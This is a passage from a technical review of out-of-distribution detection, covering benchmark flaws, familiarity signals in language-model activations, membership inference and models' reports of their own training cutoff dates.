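Suppose c is 57%, as in Species. A weak detector misses many background objects, so it accepts only 60% of the images containing them, along with 30% of the truly foreign images. Its measured FPR@95 is 0.57 × 0.60 + 0.43 × 0.30, or 47%. A better detector accepts 95% of the images with background objects and 10% of the truly foreign ones, but its measured FPR@95 is 58%, so it ranks below the weak detector. Even if it accepted no truly foreign images, its measured FPR@95 would be about 54%.

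These numbers are invented, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. In one photograph of a flying fox, a strong network correctly recognised oranges in the background and was marked wrong for accepting the image. A weaker network classified the image as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, so it was marked right for rejecting it. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent mistakes were images containing familiar objects. Removing such images lowered FPR@95 by 33 points for the Mahalanobis distance and by 26 points for maximum softmax probability.

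Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a cleaner test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), and checked each of its 5,879 images themselves. Many of the eleven detection methods they tried on it did not consistently beat maximum softmax probability, the 2016 baseline. They also made simple artificial images, some imitating the output of a failing camera. Many detectors had trouble with these supposedly easy images, especially detectors that did well on natural photographs.

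### Detecting a new style instead of a new class

The foreign images in a test often differ from the familiar ones in both content and style, so a high score does not show which difference the detector found. *ImageNet-OOD* tried to separate the two. Its 31,807 hand-checked images show 637 classes outside ImageNet's usual thousand, while differing as little as possible from ImageNet in style. The researchers compared them with ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's own classes.

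Detectors were better at flagging the renditions than the new classes, even when the two sets were about equally far from ImageNet. For most purposes the reverse would be more useful, since a drawing of a dog still has a correct label.

The researchers also ran the detectors on untrained networks with random weights, and the scores still responded strongly to changes in style. These networks had learned no classes, so the response cannot come from knowing which classes are familiar. In tests with nine detection methods and 13 network designs, many of the modern methods had no practical benefit over older ones, either for finding new classes or for catching the network's mistakes.

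### What is foreign to a model trained on the web?

What counts as a new class is fairly clear for a classifier trained from scratch on ten classes, but much less clear for a model trained on a large part of the web.

A text can be in-distribution even if nobody has written it before. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of 20 tokens, and ten trillion tokens of training text contain at most 10¹³ of them. Most of the possible passages are nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those in any training set, so a language model must handle text it hasn't trained on to be useful.

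Missing labels are no better as a criterion. Suppose a developer takes a network pretrained on web images and trains it further to distinguish cats from dogs. This task has no label for horses, but the web images probably included thousands of horses. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, add that the categories in web data are open-ended and blend into one another, so nobody can list them all and check whether one is missing.

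It therefore helps to say what an input is foreign to. Suppose a model was pretrained on web text, fine-tuned (trained further) on summaries of BBC news, and then put into an app for summarising news:

| Input | Compared with pretraining | Compared with fine-tuning | For the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A BBC article published today | Familiar | Familiar | Suitable |
| A CNN article | Familiar | Foreign | Suitable |
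| A recipe | Familiar | Foreign | Unsuitable |
| A machine log in a company's private code | Probably foreign | Foreign | Unsuitable |

The right comparison for a detector depends on the purpose of its warning. To keep recipes out of a news-summarising app, it should compare inputs with the task. A CNN article fits that task, but a warning might still be useful if the summariser was trained on BBC articles. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) recall in *AP-OOD* that such a summariser often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

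The correct answer to a familiar input can also change after training. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model trained before 2023 which team Messi plays for. The model may answer Paris Saint-Germain, although he has since moved to Inter Miami. The question may well have been in the training data word for word, so neither a membership test nor an OOD detector would warn that the answer is out of date.

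### Telling one kind of text from another

Detectors for text can be very good at recognising a distant domain. Hofmann and colleagues tested several on PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC articles. One, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2023, turns each token into a vector, averages the vectors of a text, and measures the Mahalanobis distance from the average for BBC articles. It separated BBC articles from Reddit posts with an AUC of 0.986 and from casual conversations with an AUC of 0.998, but the AUC was only 0.69 for articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

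Hofmann and colleagues argue that averaging a text's token vectors discards information. Suppose every text has two tokens, whose vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in familiar texts and (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in foreign ones. Both kinds average to (0, 0), so they can't be distinguished by any distance between averages.

Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns several directions w, and a token with vector z gets a weight proportional to

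e^(β × w·z)

Here w·z measures how far the token points in the direction w, and β controls how much extra weight such tokens get. If β is zero, all tokens count equally and the result is the ordinary average.

With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar tokens in the example have w·z values of 2 and −2, so the first gets 98% of the weight and the weighted average of w·z is 1.93. Both foreign tokens have a value of 0, so their weighted average is 0, and the two kinds of text now differ. AP-OOD learns its directions from familiar text alone, and its score is the sum of the squared differences between a text's weighted averages and those of the training texts.

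| Foreign text | FPR@95, plain average | FPR@95, AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 92.2% | 12.9% |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 64.0% | 5.8% |
| Reddit posts | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Casual conversations | 0.2% | 0.0% |

AP-OOD also averages 4.7%, far better than the 27.8% of the best earlier method in the comparison. Nearly all of the improvement is on other news articles, where the earlier method was close to useless.

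Translation was much harder. Hofmann and colleagues trained an English-to-French model and tested it on eight other collections, including medical texts, film subtitles and the Koran. The best earlier method had an average FPR@95 of 77.1%, and AP-OOD lowered this only to 70.4%. AP-OOD accepted 94% of the sentences in a collection of news. But the news collection came from the same translation workshop as the training data, so it is debatable whether a detector should flag these sentences at all.

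The best score also depended on the task. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns its own output a lower probability, had an average AUC of 0.72 in translation and 0.64 in summarisation. For CNN and *Daily Mail* articles it was 0.42, worse than guessing. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that a sentence has only a few good translations while an article has many good summaries, so a summariser spreads probability across many possible outputs even when the article is similar to its training data.

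### Larger language models

Hofmann and colleagues mostly tested small models built for one task. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes a study by Liu and colleagues of LLaMA, a family of larger, general-purpose language models. Liu and colleagues tried common detectors both before and after fine-tuning. They found that the models could detect foreign text without any fine-tuning, that fine-tuning on familiar text could improve detection, and that a simple score worked very well. This score compares the directions of two vectors u and v:

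cosine distance = 1 − (u·v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

It is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. According to the survey, it works well because these models spread texts out in all directions, whereas earlier models tended to place them in a narrow cone.

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning can make detection worse. Uppaal and colleagues found, in a 2023 study cited by Ganguly and colleagues, that pretrained models group texts by domain and that fine-tuning for a task breaks up these groups. Out-of-distribution texts can then fall into the gaps. Both findings could be right, since a pretrained model may already separate distant domains well, while fine-tuning teaches it which ordinary texts belong to the task.

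Another method in the survey makes the comparison with fine-tuning explicit. It subtracts the average log-likelihood of a text under the pretrained model from the average under the fine-tuned one. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on medical notes, and the scores in nats per token are as follows:

| Text | Pretrained model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New medical note | −2.4 | −1.9 | +0.5 |
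| Court judgment | −2.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 |

The court judgment is more predictable to the pretrained model than the note is, so neither is likely to be foreign to pretraining. The difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' scores shows that the judgment is foreign to the fine-tuning data. This is the same calculation as the reference ratio in membership inference, and a positive value does not show that the model trained on this particular note. Ganguly and colleagues object that the method requires running two large models and assumes that the pretrained one covers every kind of foreign text.

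Deciding what is foreign to all of a large language model's training data is harder still. Hofmann and colleagues give three reasons: the data is often secret, it covers so much that foreign examples are hard to find, and training has several phases that use different data. They also warn that most plausible kinds of foreign input remain untested.

### Harmful prompts as foreign text

*Trust The Typical*, the detector by Ganguly and colleagues that learns only from safe prompts, avoids part of this problem. It counts a prompt as familiar if the prompt resembles a collection of ordinary, safe requests, regardless of what the language model was trained on.

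The detector tested on offensive tweets in the previous section had widely varying results on other collections. It separated safe prompts from those in AdvBench, a set of attacks on language models, with an AUC of 0.97. On BeaverTails and XSTest, two other collections of harmful prompts, its better version reached only 0.73 and 0.68, while an existing safety filter reached 0.85 and 0.84. When set to catch 95% of the harmful prompts in these two collections, the detector wrongly flagged about 80% of safe ones.

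Some of the high scores are also hard to interpret. The detector was trained on English prompts, yet its AUC was 0.98 for toxic text in Japanese and above 0.99 for prompts that break rules about computer code. In each test, the safe prompts came from the same general collection in English. A detector could therefore score well by separating Japanese or code from general English text, much as detectors in the membership tests separated old and new Wikipedia pages by date. Testing it on safe Japanese prompts and safe prompts about code would show whether it detects harm.

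A fairer test used OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that existing filters tend to refuse. When set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, one version wrongly flagged 22% of these safe prompts. This suggests that it detects more than topic or language, though that many wrong refusals would annoy chatbot users.

### Losing accuracy and failing to give a warning

A model can handle an unusual input badly, and it can also fail to signal that the input is unusual. OODBench measures how well vision-language models, which answer questions about images, handle unusual inputs.

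Lin and colleagues started with photographs of everyday scenes and city streets, along with labels for the objects in them. They used two other models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each label fits its image. A low score, or a better score for another label, suggests that the object is in the background or looks unusual. They put an item in the "hard" group if both models gave this result and in the "simple" group if only one did.

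The test includes two questions, whether an image contains a certain object and whether it lacks that object. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Familiar items | Simple OOD items | Hard OOD items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (8B) | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

These models are all old, so their scores do not describe current ones. The scores still show that a model can fail on common objects in ordinary photographs, even when the objects belong to classes the model was trained on.

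OODBench let the models answer only yes or no, so it did not measure whether they could have warned the user. Suppose one model answers 65% of the hard questions correctly and flags the rest as needing help, while another answers 90% correctly and never flags any. OODBench would score the second model higher, but a driver might be safer with the first.

Lin and colleagues could not inspect the training data of closed models such as GPT-4o, so they also relied partly on the drop in accuracy as evidence that the benchmark's items were OOD for those models. But an item can be hard without being OOD. A distant traffic light may cover too few pixels to recognise easily, even if the training images included thousands of distant traffic lights.

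Accuracy can also change when the distance from the training data stays the same. When Lin and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, Gemini's accuracy on the hard items rose from 63.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-4o's accuracy on familiar items fell from 92.0% to 78.1%. The images and the models' training were the same with and without the instruction.

### Detecting the model's mistakes instead

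Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should aim to catch a model's mistakes and that foreignness is only a stand-in for them. If f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the correct one, the model's scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An ideal monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others, whatever their source. It would accept a brightened photograph that the network still labels correctly and reject an ordinary one that the network mislabels.

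To see how far the two aims differ, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew which dataset each image came from. They measured how many of a network's mistakes this detector would catch. The tests used two network designs and 27 foreign datasets, which included new classes, altered images and images an attacker had changed to fool the network.

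In most tests with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's mistakes, because networks also misclassify some familiar images. It missed more with altered images and attacks, and it rejected many images the network had labelled correctly.

Even the 7% depends on how many foreign images are in the test. Suppose a network is 95% accurate on familiar images and always wrong about new classes, because it has no label for them. If half of 10,000 images are foreign, it makes 5,000 mistakes on those and 250 on the others, so a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of the mistakes. If only 1% are foreign, it makes 100 mistakes on those and 495 on the others, so the same detector catches only 17% of the mistakes.

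Which detector looks best also depends on what it is meant to detect. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that they ranked differently for detecting foreign images than for detecting mistakes. A monitor called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of mistakes but not the largest share of foreign images.

Changing the aim can also change how a monitor learns. Monitors usually treat all training images as examples of safe inputs, but one network in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out, the average share of mistakes that Outside-the-Box caught rose from 75% to 77%. The gain is small, but it clearly shows the difference between the two aims, because the excluded images all came from the training set.

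One drawback of this approach is that the errors a monitor must detect are specific to one model. After retraining, a network may get different images wrong, so its developers have to test the monitor again. Testing error detection also requires the correct answers, whereas an OOD test needs only the source of each input. Correct answers are easy to get for labelled photographs, but a summary or an essay may have many good versions. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that tests of uncertainty in language models mostly use short questions with a single right answer.

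A test of error detection still needs some foreign inputs, since a monitor that catches mistakes on ordinary photographs may miss those on unfamiliar ones. Guérin and colleagues recommend adding them and say that researchers rarely do. A poor choice of foreign inputs can make the results misleading in the same ways as in an OOD benchmark.

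## Do language models carry an internal signal of familiarity?

Researchers have found several signals of familiarity in the activations of language models. Different signals track how well known a name is, how recently the model trained on it, whether the model trained on a particular text, and whether the model lacks a piece of knowledge. Much of the evidence comes from linear probes, which learn whatever separates two groups of examples. The meaning of a probe's score therefore depends on how researchers chose the groups.

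### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, processes the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They asked the model for facts about each name, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels describe what the model can recall, so a name could appear many times in the training data and still count as unknown.

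They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions out of thousands:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x stands for the activations at the last token of the name, each d is a fixed direction, and b is a constant. Each a, known as a latent, gives the strength of one direction and is zero for most inputs. To find latents that respond to known names, they calculated

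separation score = (share of known names on which the latent is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

For example, a latent that is active on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. To score latents for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four types of name, which ruled out latents that worked only for one type, such as films.

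One of the chosen latents was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, and "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. The latents for unknown names were active more often on these songs, and those for known names less often. But the songs were both absent from the training data (with perhaps a few exceptions) and unknown to the models, so this test can't show which of the two properties the latents respond to.

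Ferrando and colleagues also used the latents to change the model's behaviour, by adding a large multiple of a latent's direction to its activations, a method called steering. The model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions when they added the direction for unknown names. Adding the direction for known names made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss.

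Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal mechanisms of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. As quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, they explain that the model has "default" circuits that make it decline to answer. Features that respond to known things inhibit these circuits. If such features respond to a person's name but the model lacks the fact in question, they can still inhibit the circuits, and the model may make something up.

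### Does the signal control what the model does?

Three replications from 2026 confirm that known and unknown names produce different activations, but they provide much less support for the idea that the published features control whether a model answers.

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested the original latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The latents separated known from unknown names with AUCs of 0.874 and 0.745, and strong steering raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. But steering pushes a latent far beyond the values it takes on ordinary text. When Che and Li set the latent for unknown names to a value near the top of its natural range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. A value beyond that range raised it by 12 points.

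The model declined to answer about 28 percentage points more often for unknown names than for known ones. Copying the unknown-name latent's value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known name reproduced only 12% of that difference, or about three points, and this too could be due to chance.

Another of their experiments changed the name in a question but not the thing it refers to, for example by calling a video game "Battlefield Play4Free" or "BFP4F". The known-name latent had higher values for common names than for rare ones. The game and the model's training are the same in both questions, so the latent responds partly to the wording. The model's answers were also 11.2 percentage points more accurate with common names. Copying all the activations at that point from the common-name question into the rare-name question recovered almost the whole gain, but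 copying the latent alone recovered none, so the information that improves the answer must be elsewhere in the activations.

Che and Li found a larger effect with a broader signal, the average activations for unknown names minus the average for known names. This gives a single direction without a sparse autoencoder. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction from unknown-name questions into known-name questions reproduced 89% of the difference in declining between the two, but removing it from unknown-name questions eliminated only 7%. In Gemma the figures were 27% and 61%. Removal may have had little effect in Llama because other parts of the network carry the same information and make up for the loss.

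Vicentino repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*. The best single latent had an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for an ordinary linear probe, though the difference was within the margin of error. Steering with one latent didn't improve the model's choice of when to decline. Switching off 200 latents raised the rate of wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77% and reduced the rate of correct ones from 8% to zero.

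*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared questions about real things with questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer of Gemma 2 2B onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. Yet when the researchers added the average difference between the two groups' activations to the model's activations, it declined less often and made up more answers. The direction that best distinguishes invented names is evidently different from the one that makes the model decline.

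Part of the signal may come from rare or odd-looking tokens. Galeone and colleagues could also tell real from invented names with 83% accuracy using only the length of the vector that represents the name's token before the first layer. But they found that one part of the network separated common real names from obscure real ones with an AUC of 0.993, so invented spellings can't be the whole explanation.

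### Famous names and reliable facts

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, on three groups of names instead of two: famous, real but obscure, and invented. Each group had 42 names each for athletes, cities, writers and musicians.

Brzezinka measured how concentrated each model's activity was in a few neurons just before it began to answer. This measure needs no training examples and separated famous from invented names with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00 at every model size. The number of tokens in an athlete's name gave an AUC of only 0.61 or 0.68, depending on the model. Choosing the best of many layers can produce a good score by luck, so Brzezinka shuffled the labels repeatedly and chose the best layer again each time. Only one shuffle in twenty scored above about 0.70 to 0.74.

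Famous names were just as easy to separate from obscure real ones, with AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00, so the signal mainly reflects fame. A lower-league footballer may well appear in the training data, in which case a membership test should group him with Robert Lewandowski.

The same models often got the facts wrong. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and counted the athletes for whom all five were correct:

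| Model size (parameters) | Strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Even the smallest model had a nearly perfect signal for famous names, although it got almost nothing right about them. Strict grading also penalised some answers that the length limit had cut off, which explains part of the gap between the two columns.

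It was much harder to predict which answers about famous athletes would be correct. One probe reached an AUC of 0.93, but another scored below its shuffled-label threshold. Ferrando and colleagues had also needed a different latent to predict a small Gemma model's mistakes, and that latent reached an AUC of only 0.73.

The Bielik models did not act on the signal either. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of whom were obscure or invented, they declined twice and hedged once. Describing such a state in words is a further ability, which Lindsey (2026) calls "highly unreliable and context-dependent" in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

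### When the model learned a name

Krasheninnikov and colleagues controlled exposure much more closely in their six-batch experiment by choosing when the model trained on each made-up alias. Their probe distinguished first-batch aliases from last-batch ones about 90% of the time.

Several precautions make this hard to dismiss. A real name would bring in everything the model had learned about the person earlier, which is why they used aliases. All the aliases had the same number of tokens, and the test question, such as what an alias means, had a form that the model had not met while learning them. The probe's accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when they:

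- mixed all six batches together from the start
- used a model that had not trained on the aliases
- shuffled the probe's labels

The probe might still have been detecting only that the model was more confident about recent aliases. To check this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues calculated six statistics of the activations, such as their overall size, and seven of the model's predictions, such as entropy. For each set of statistics, they grouped examples with similar values into bins and discarded examples until each bin had as many early aliases as late ones. At most token positions, a probe trained on the remaining examples did about as well as one trained on a random selection of the same size. Confidence measured over longer continuations explained a few percentage points of the probe's accuracy, but most of the signal remained.

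What the probe detects is less clear. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier batches, that batch moved toward the "most recent" end of the scale, so the signal can't be the date of first exposure. Training on a batch for 15 passes instead of 5 moved it further toward that end, so the amount of exposure matters too. After 30 more passes through all the batches mixed together, when every alias was equally recent, the probe was still correct about 63% of the time.

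Aliases the model had never trained on lay at the opposite end of the scale from those it had trained on most recently. On one version of the scale, the oldest batch became indistinguishable from batches the model had not yet trained on, though a different direction still separated them. Someone who used that version to detect unseen aliases would mistake the oldest batch for unseen ones.

The signal was also much weaker for individual training items. In a separate test, every alias appeared in two batches but with different questions, for example about date of birth in one and occupation in the other. A probe correctly identified which batch contained a given question only about 60% of the time, and further mixed training removed the signal completely. So the activations contain a lot of information about when the model learned about a subject, but very little about when it trained on a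 particular sentence.

These models had at most eight billion parameters, and the data was a narrow set of facts added after pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether the same signal develops when a model trains from scratch.

### Whether the model trained on a text

In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a text was in the model's training data. Each probe used the activations from one layer.

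| Model and texts | How members and non-members differ | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, WikiMIA-2024-Hard | before or after a cutoff date | 0.78 |
| Tulu 3, WildChat conversations | included in post-training or held out | 0.605 |
| Tulu 3, Aya instructions | included in post-training or held out | 0.553 |

Dai and colleagues compared each probe with a blind baseline that used word frequencies and surface statistics of the text. They also retrained the probes on shuffled labels, which should give an AUC of about 0.5. They counted a probe as informative only if it beat the blind baseline and the shuffled version stayed at chance.

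The 0.78 comes from the date-split set, where a probe could beat the blind baseline without detecting familiarity. A language model's activations represent much more about a text's meaning than word counts do, so a probe could learn that some texts describe newer events even if training on the others left no trace. Running the same probe on a model that trained on neither group would help to rule this out. The probes did little better than guessing on the held-out texts, which are a fairer test.

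A probe can also miss a trace of training that is visible in the model's output. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a few dozen mathematics problems, the ordinary loss score identified members with an AUC of 0.61. The probe's AUC ranged from 0.30 to 0.55 across the layers, which was not clearly better than before fine-tuning. A probe that takes thousands of activations as input is hard to train on such a small sample.

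### Information that is present and information the model uses

Dai and colleagues therefore turned to a more detailed measure. Instead of asking a probe for a yes-or-no answer, they asked how well each layer's activations predict the next token of a text. They calculated three losses for the correct token:

- L_null, from a baseline that uses only how common each token is
- L_probe, from a linear probe trained to predict the token from the activations
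- L_output, from the model's own output layer applied directly to those activations

From these they defined

decodable information D = L_null − L_probe

used information U = L_null − L_output

Suppose the losses are 5.0, 3.0 and 4.2 nats. Then D is 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0 and U is 5.0 − 4.2 = 0.8, so the activations contain at least 1.2 nats of information about the token that the output layer can't yet use. To isolate the effect of membership, Dai and colleagues measured how much training changed each quantity for members and subtracted the change for non-members.

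Ordinary fine-tuning raised both D and U more for members than for non-members. Another test used a membership attack that trains a model with rewards (reinforcement learning) to reconstruct candidate texts. At the last layer, this attack left U 0.18 to 0.20 nats higher for members than for non-members but hardly changed the difference in D. The attack seems to work by making existing information easier for the output layer to use.

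"Used" here means only that the model's output layer could read the information, whereas Che and Li tested whether removing a signal changes what the model does.

These measures may detect little after some kinds of training. Dai and colleagues added 64 mathematics problems to reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The loss on the written solutions identified those problems with an AUC of 0.494, compared with 0.908 after ordinary fine-tuning with the same number of passes over them. The differences in D and U between members and non-members were also close to zero. Yet the model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the problems it had trained on and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on comparable ones it had not. The model never received the written solutions during reinforcement learning, so a test based on them had almost nothing to detect.

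### What a larger model would know

A model can also be uncertain about text for reasons unrelated to whether it was trained on that text. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Vänern is the largest lake in". This has essentially one right continuation, so a model that is uncertain about what comes next lacks knowledge. After only "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, so even a perfectly informed model would be uncertain.

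Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model to tell these cases apart. They collected tokens that LLaMA 7B was uncertain about and looked at LLaMA 65B's predictions for them. If the larger model was almost certain, they attributed the smaller one's uncertainty to missing knowledge. If the larger model was about as uncertain as the smaller one, they assumed that several continuations were possible. They then trained a linear probe to predict which case applied from the smaller model's activations alone.

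The two models tend to be uncertain in the same places, so a probe could score well just by tracking the smaller model's entropy. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore compared only tokens for which that entropy fell in a narrow range. They also balanced the data by preceding token, since almost anything can follow a full stop. With these controls, the smaller model's entropy gave an AUC of 0.54 on Wikipedia, while the probe reached 0.93. The same probe, trained only on Wikipedia, had an AUC of 0.88 on Stack Exchange, 0.81 on proceedings of the European Parliament and 0.79 on computer code.

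This is fairly strong evidence that the activations contain information about missing knowledge. The signal can't be one of membership, because all the Wikipedia articles were newer than the models' training data, and the probe was separating tokens within texts that neither model had trained on. The experiment required new text because a larger model that had memorised an article would be certain for the wrong reason.

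However, these figures are for an easier task than real use, because they leave out tokens for which the larger model was only moderately certain. When Ahdritz and colleagues included these tokens, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%. The larger model also lacks some facts. If neither model has learned the name of a village's mayor, the method wrongly treats the question as one with many good answers.

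They also tried a method without a probe, which puts a possible next word into the prompt and measures how readily the model repeats it. A model that lacks knowledge should copy the word more often. The method had an AUC of 0.68 on the same two LLaMA models, but did little or no better than guessing on Pythia models.

### Why none of these is a general detector of unseen inputs

A name probe would probably class a newly written paragraph about LeBron James as familiar, although no model has trained on it. The probe could also class a tiny village's name as unknown even if the model had trained once on a page about the village. A probe for missing knowledge might give either result for either text, depending on which word comes next. Only a membership probe is meant to detect whether the model trained on a text, and it is barely better than guessing when the comparison is fair.

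Most of these signals also depend on where and how researchers look for them. The name latents work at the last token of a name, so it is unclear what they would show for a proof, a poem or a page of code. Brzezinka's probes usually still worked on a new type of name, but did much worse in some cases where the wording of the question changed from "who is" to "what is". When Brzezinka used the same wording for writers and cities, probes trained on writers identified famous cities almost perfectly.

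Probes can also be unreliable on inputs unlike their training data. A probe trained on famous and invented names has learned only to tell those two groups apart, so it could give any score to an input unlike either. The near-perfect AUCs also come from datasets with similar numbers of examples from two clearly different groups, while real questions include many moderately well-known people.

A better test would vary fame and exposure separately, using new texts about famous subjects and old texts about obscure ones. The coin-flip experiment on OLMo 2 provides thousands of matched documents for which we know whether each was in the training data. Training probes on some of those pairs and testing them on the rest would show whether the activations contain evidence of membership that is absent from the token probabilities.

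## Can a language model say what it was trained on and what is new to it?

A language model can answer fluently when asked when its training data ends, whether it knows a fact or whether it trained on a passage, but its answers may bear little relation to what happened in training. People use these answers because getting them requires no access to the model's weights or probabilities. For example, researchers who test models as forecasters sometimes ask a model for its cutoff date and then test it only on later events.

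### Where an answer can come from

A model can give a correct answer about its own training in several ways:

- **It repeats a learned fact.** The training data, or the instructions a developer adds to a conversation, may state the cutoff date.
- **It uses a clue in the question.** A passage that mentions an event from last week is probably too new, and one that reads like Wikipedia was probably included.
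- **It draws on an internal trace.** Training on the passage changed the weights, and this change affects the answer when the model processes the passage again.

Only an internal trace would tell an outsider something that the developer's documentation or the passage itself does not.

One way to separate these cases is to ask a second model the same question. *Looking Inward* (2024) defines a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and the second model can't, even after learning from the first model's training data.

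The definition needs adjusting for membership, because a second model that learned from the same data would have trained on the passage too. Suppose two models are trained identically, except that each gets a different passage from a matched pair, assigned by coin flip. If both models later pick the same passage as the one they trained on, they are responding to something in the text. If each reliably picks its own over many pairs, their answers depend on which passage they trained on.

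### What models answer about their cutoff date

LLMLagBench, the news benchmark by Pęzik and colleagues, lets readers compare each model's published cutoff, the cutoff the model gives when asked, and the dates when its accuracy dropped sharply. Accuracy scores run from 0 to 2.

| Model | Published cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | April 2023, August 2023 |
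| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok-3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | August 2024 | January 2023, March 2024 |

The first four models gave knowledge cutoff dates between six months and about two years before their last measured drop. They could answer questions about events after the dates they gave.

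The models were probably repeating text about other models. Both GPT-OSS models and OpenChat 3.5 gave September 2021 as their cutoff, which is the published cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT. Many ChatGPT replies containing that date are on the web, and later models may have learned to reproduce them. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-120B may instead have given this answer because its developer trained it to be cautious about what it claims to know.

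GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout gave exactly the cutoff dates their developers published, which they also seem to have learned as facts. For Llama 4 Scout, the measured drop in performance came five months before that date. A model can therefore report its documented cutoff correctly even if its ability to answer questions declines earlier.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tested checkpoints from different stages of training to find where self-reports come from. The behaviour it measured stayed flat in an OLMo base model over four trillion tokens of pretraining, even though the data contained the kind of text that was supposed to teach it. Self-reports therefore more likely come from the later stages, where developers train a model to act as an assistant.

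A single cutoff date may also misdescribe a model's training data. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the developer first trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of newer material.

The same test also measures how often models decline to answer questions about events that are new to them, because the prompt told them to write "I don't know" instead of speculating. After the last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions, Gemma 3 27B 46%, and the smaller Gemma 3 4B 13%. But Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 29% of questions about its best-covered period. Some questions contain a date, such as one about a shooting in New York "early on December 4, 2024", so a model could decline them because of the date alone. Comparing these with undated questions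 would show how much the date matters.

### Pairing each answer with a claim

Qian and colleagues tested claims about single facts. Their benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly figures such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 month-end share prices, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The correct answer is the value published at the time, not a later revision.

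Each fact first appears as a plain multiple-choice question. For US inflation in June 2023, the options are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. For interest rates, the options are raised, lowered or unchanged.

A separate question then lists each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" followed by a best guess. The model's choice therefore gives both an answer and a claim about whether it knows the value, and it has to pick a value even if it claims not to know.

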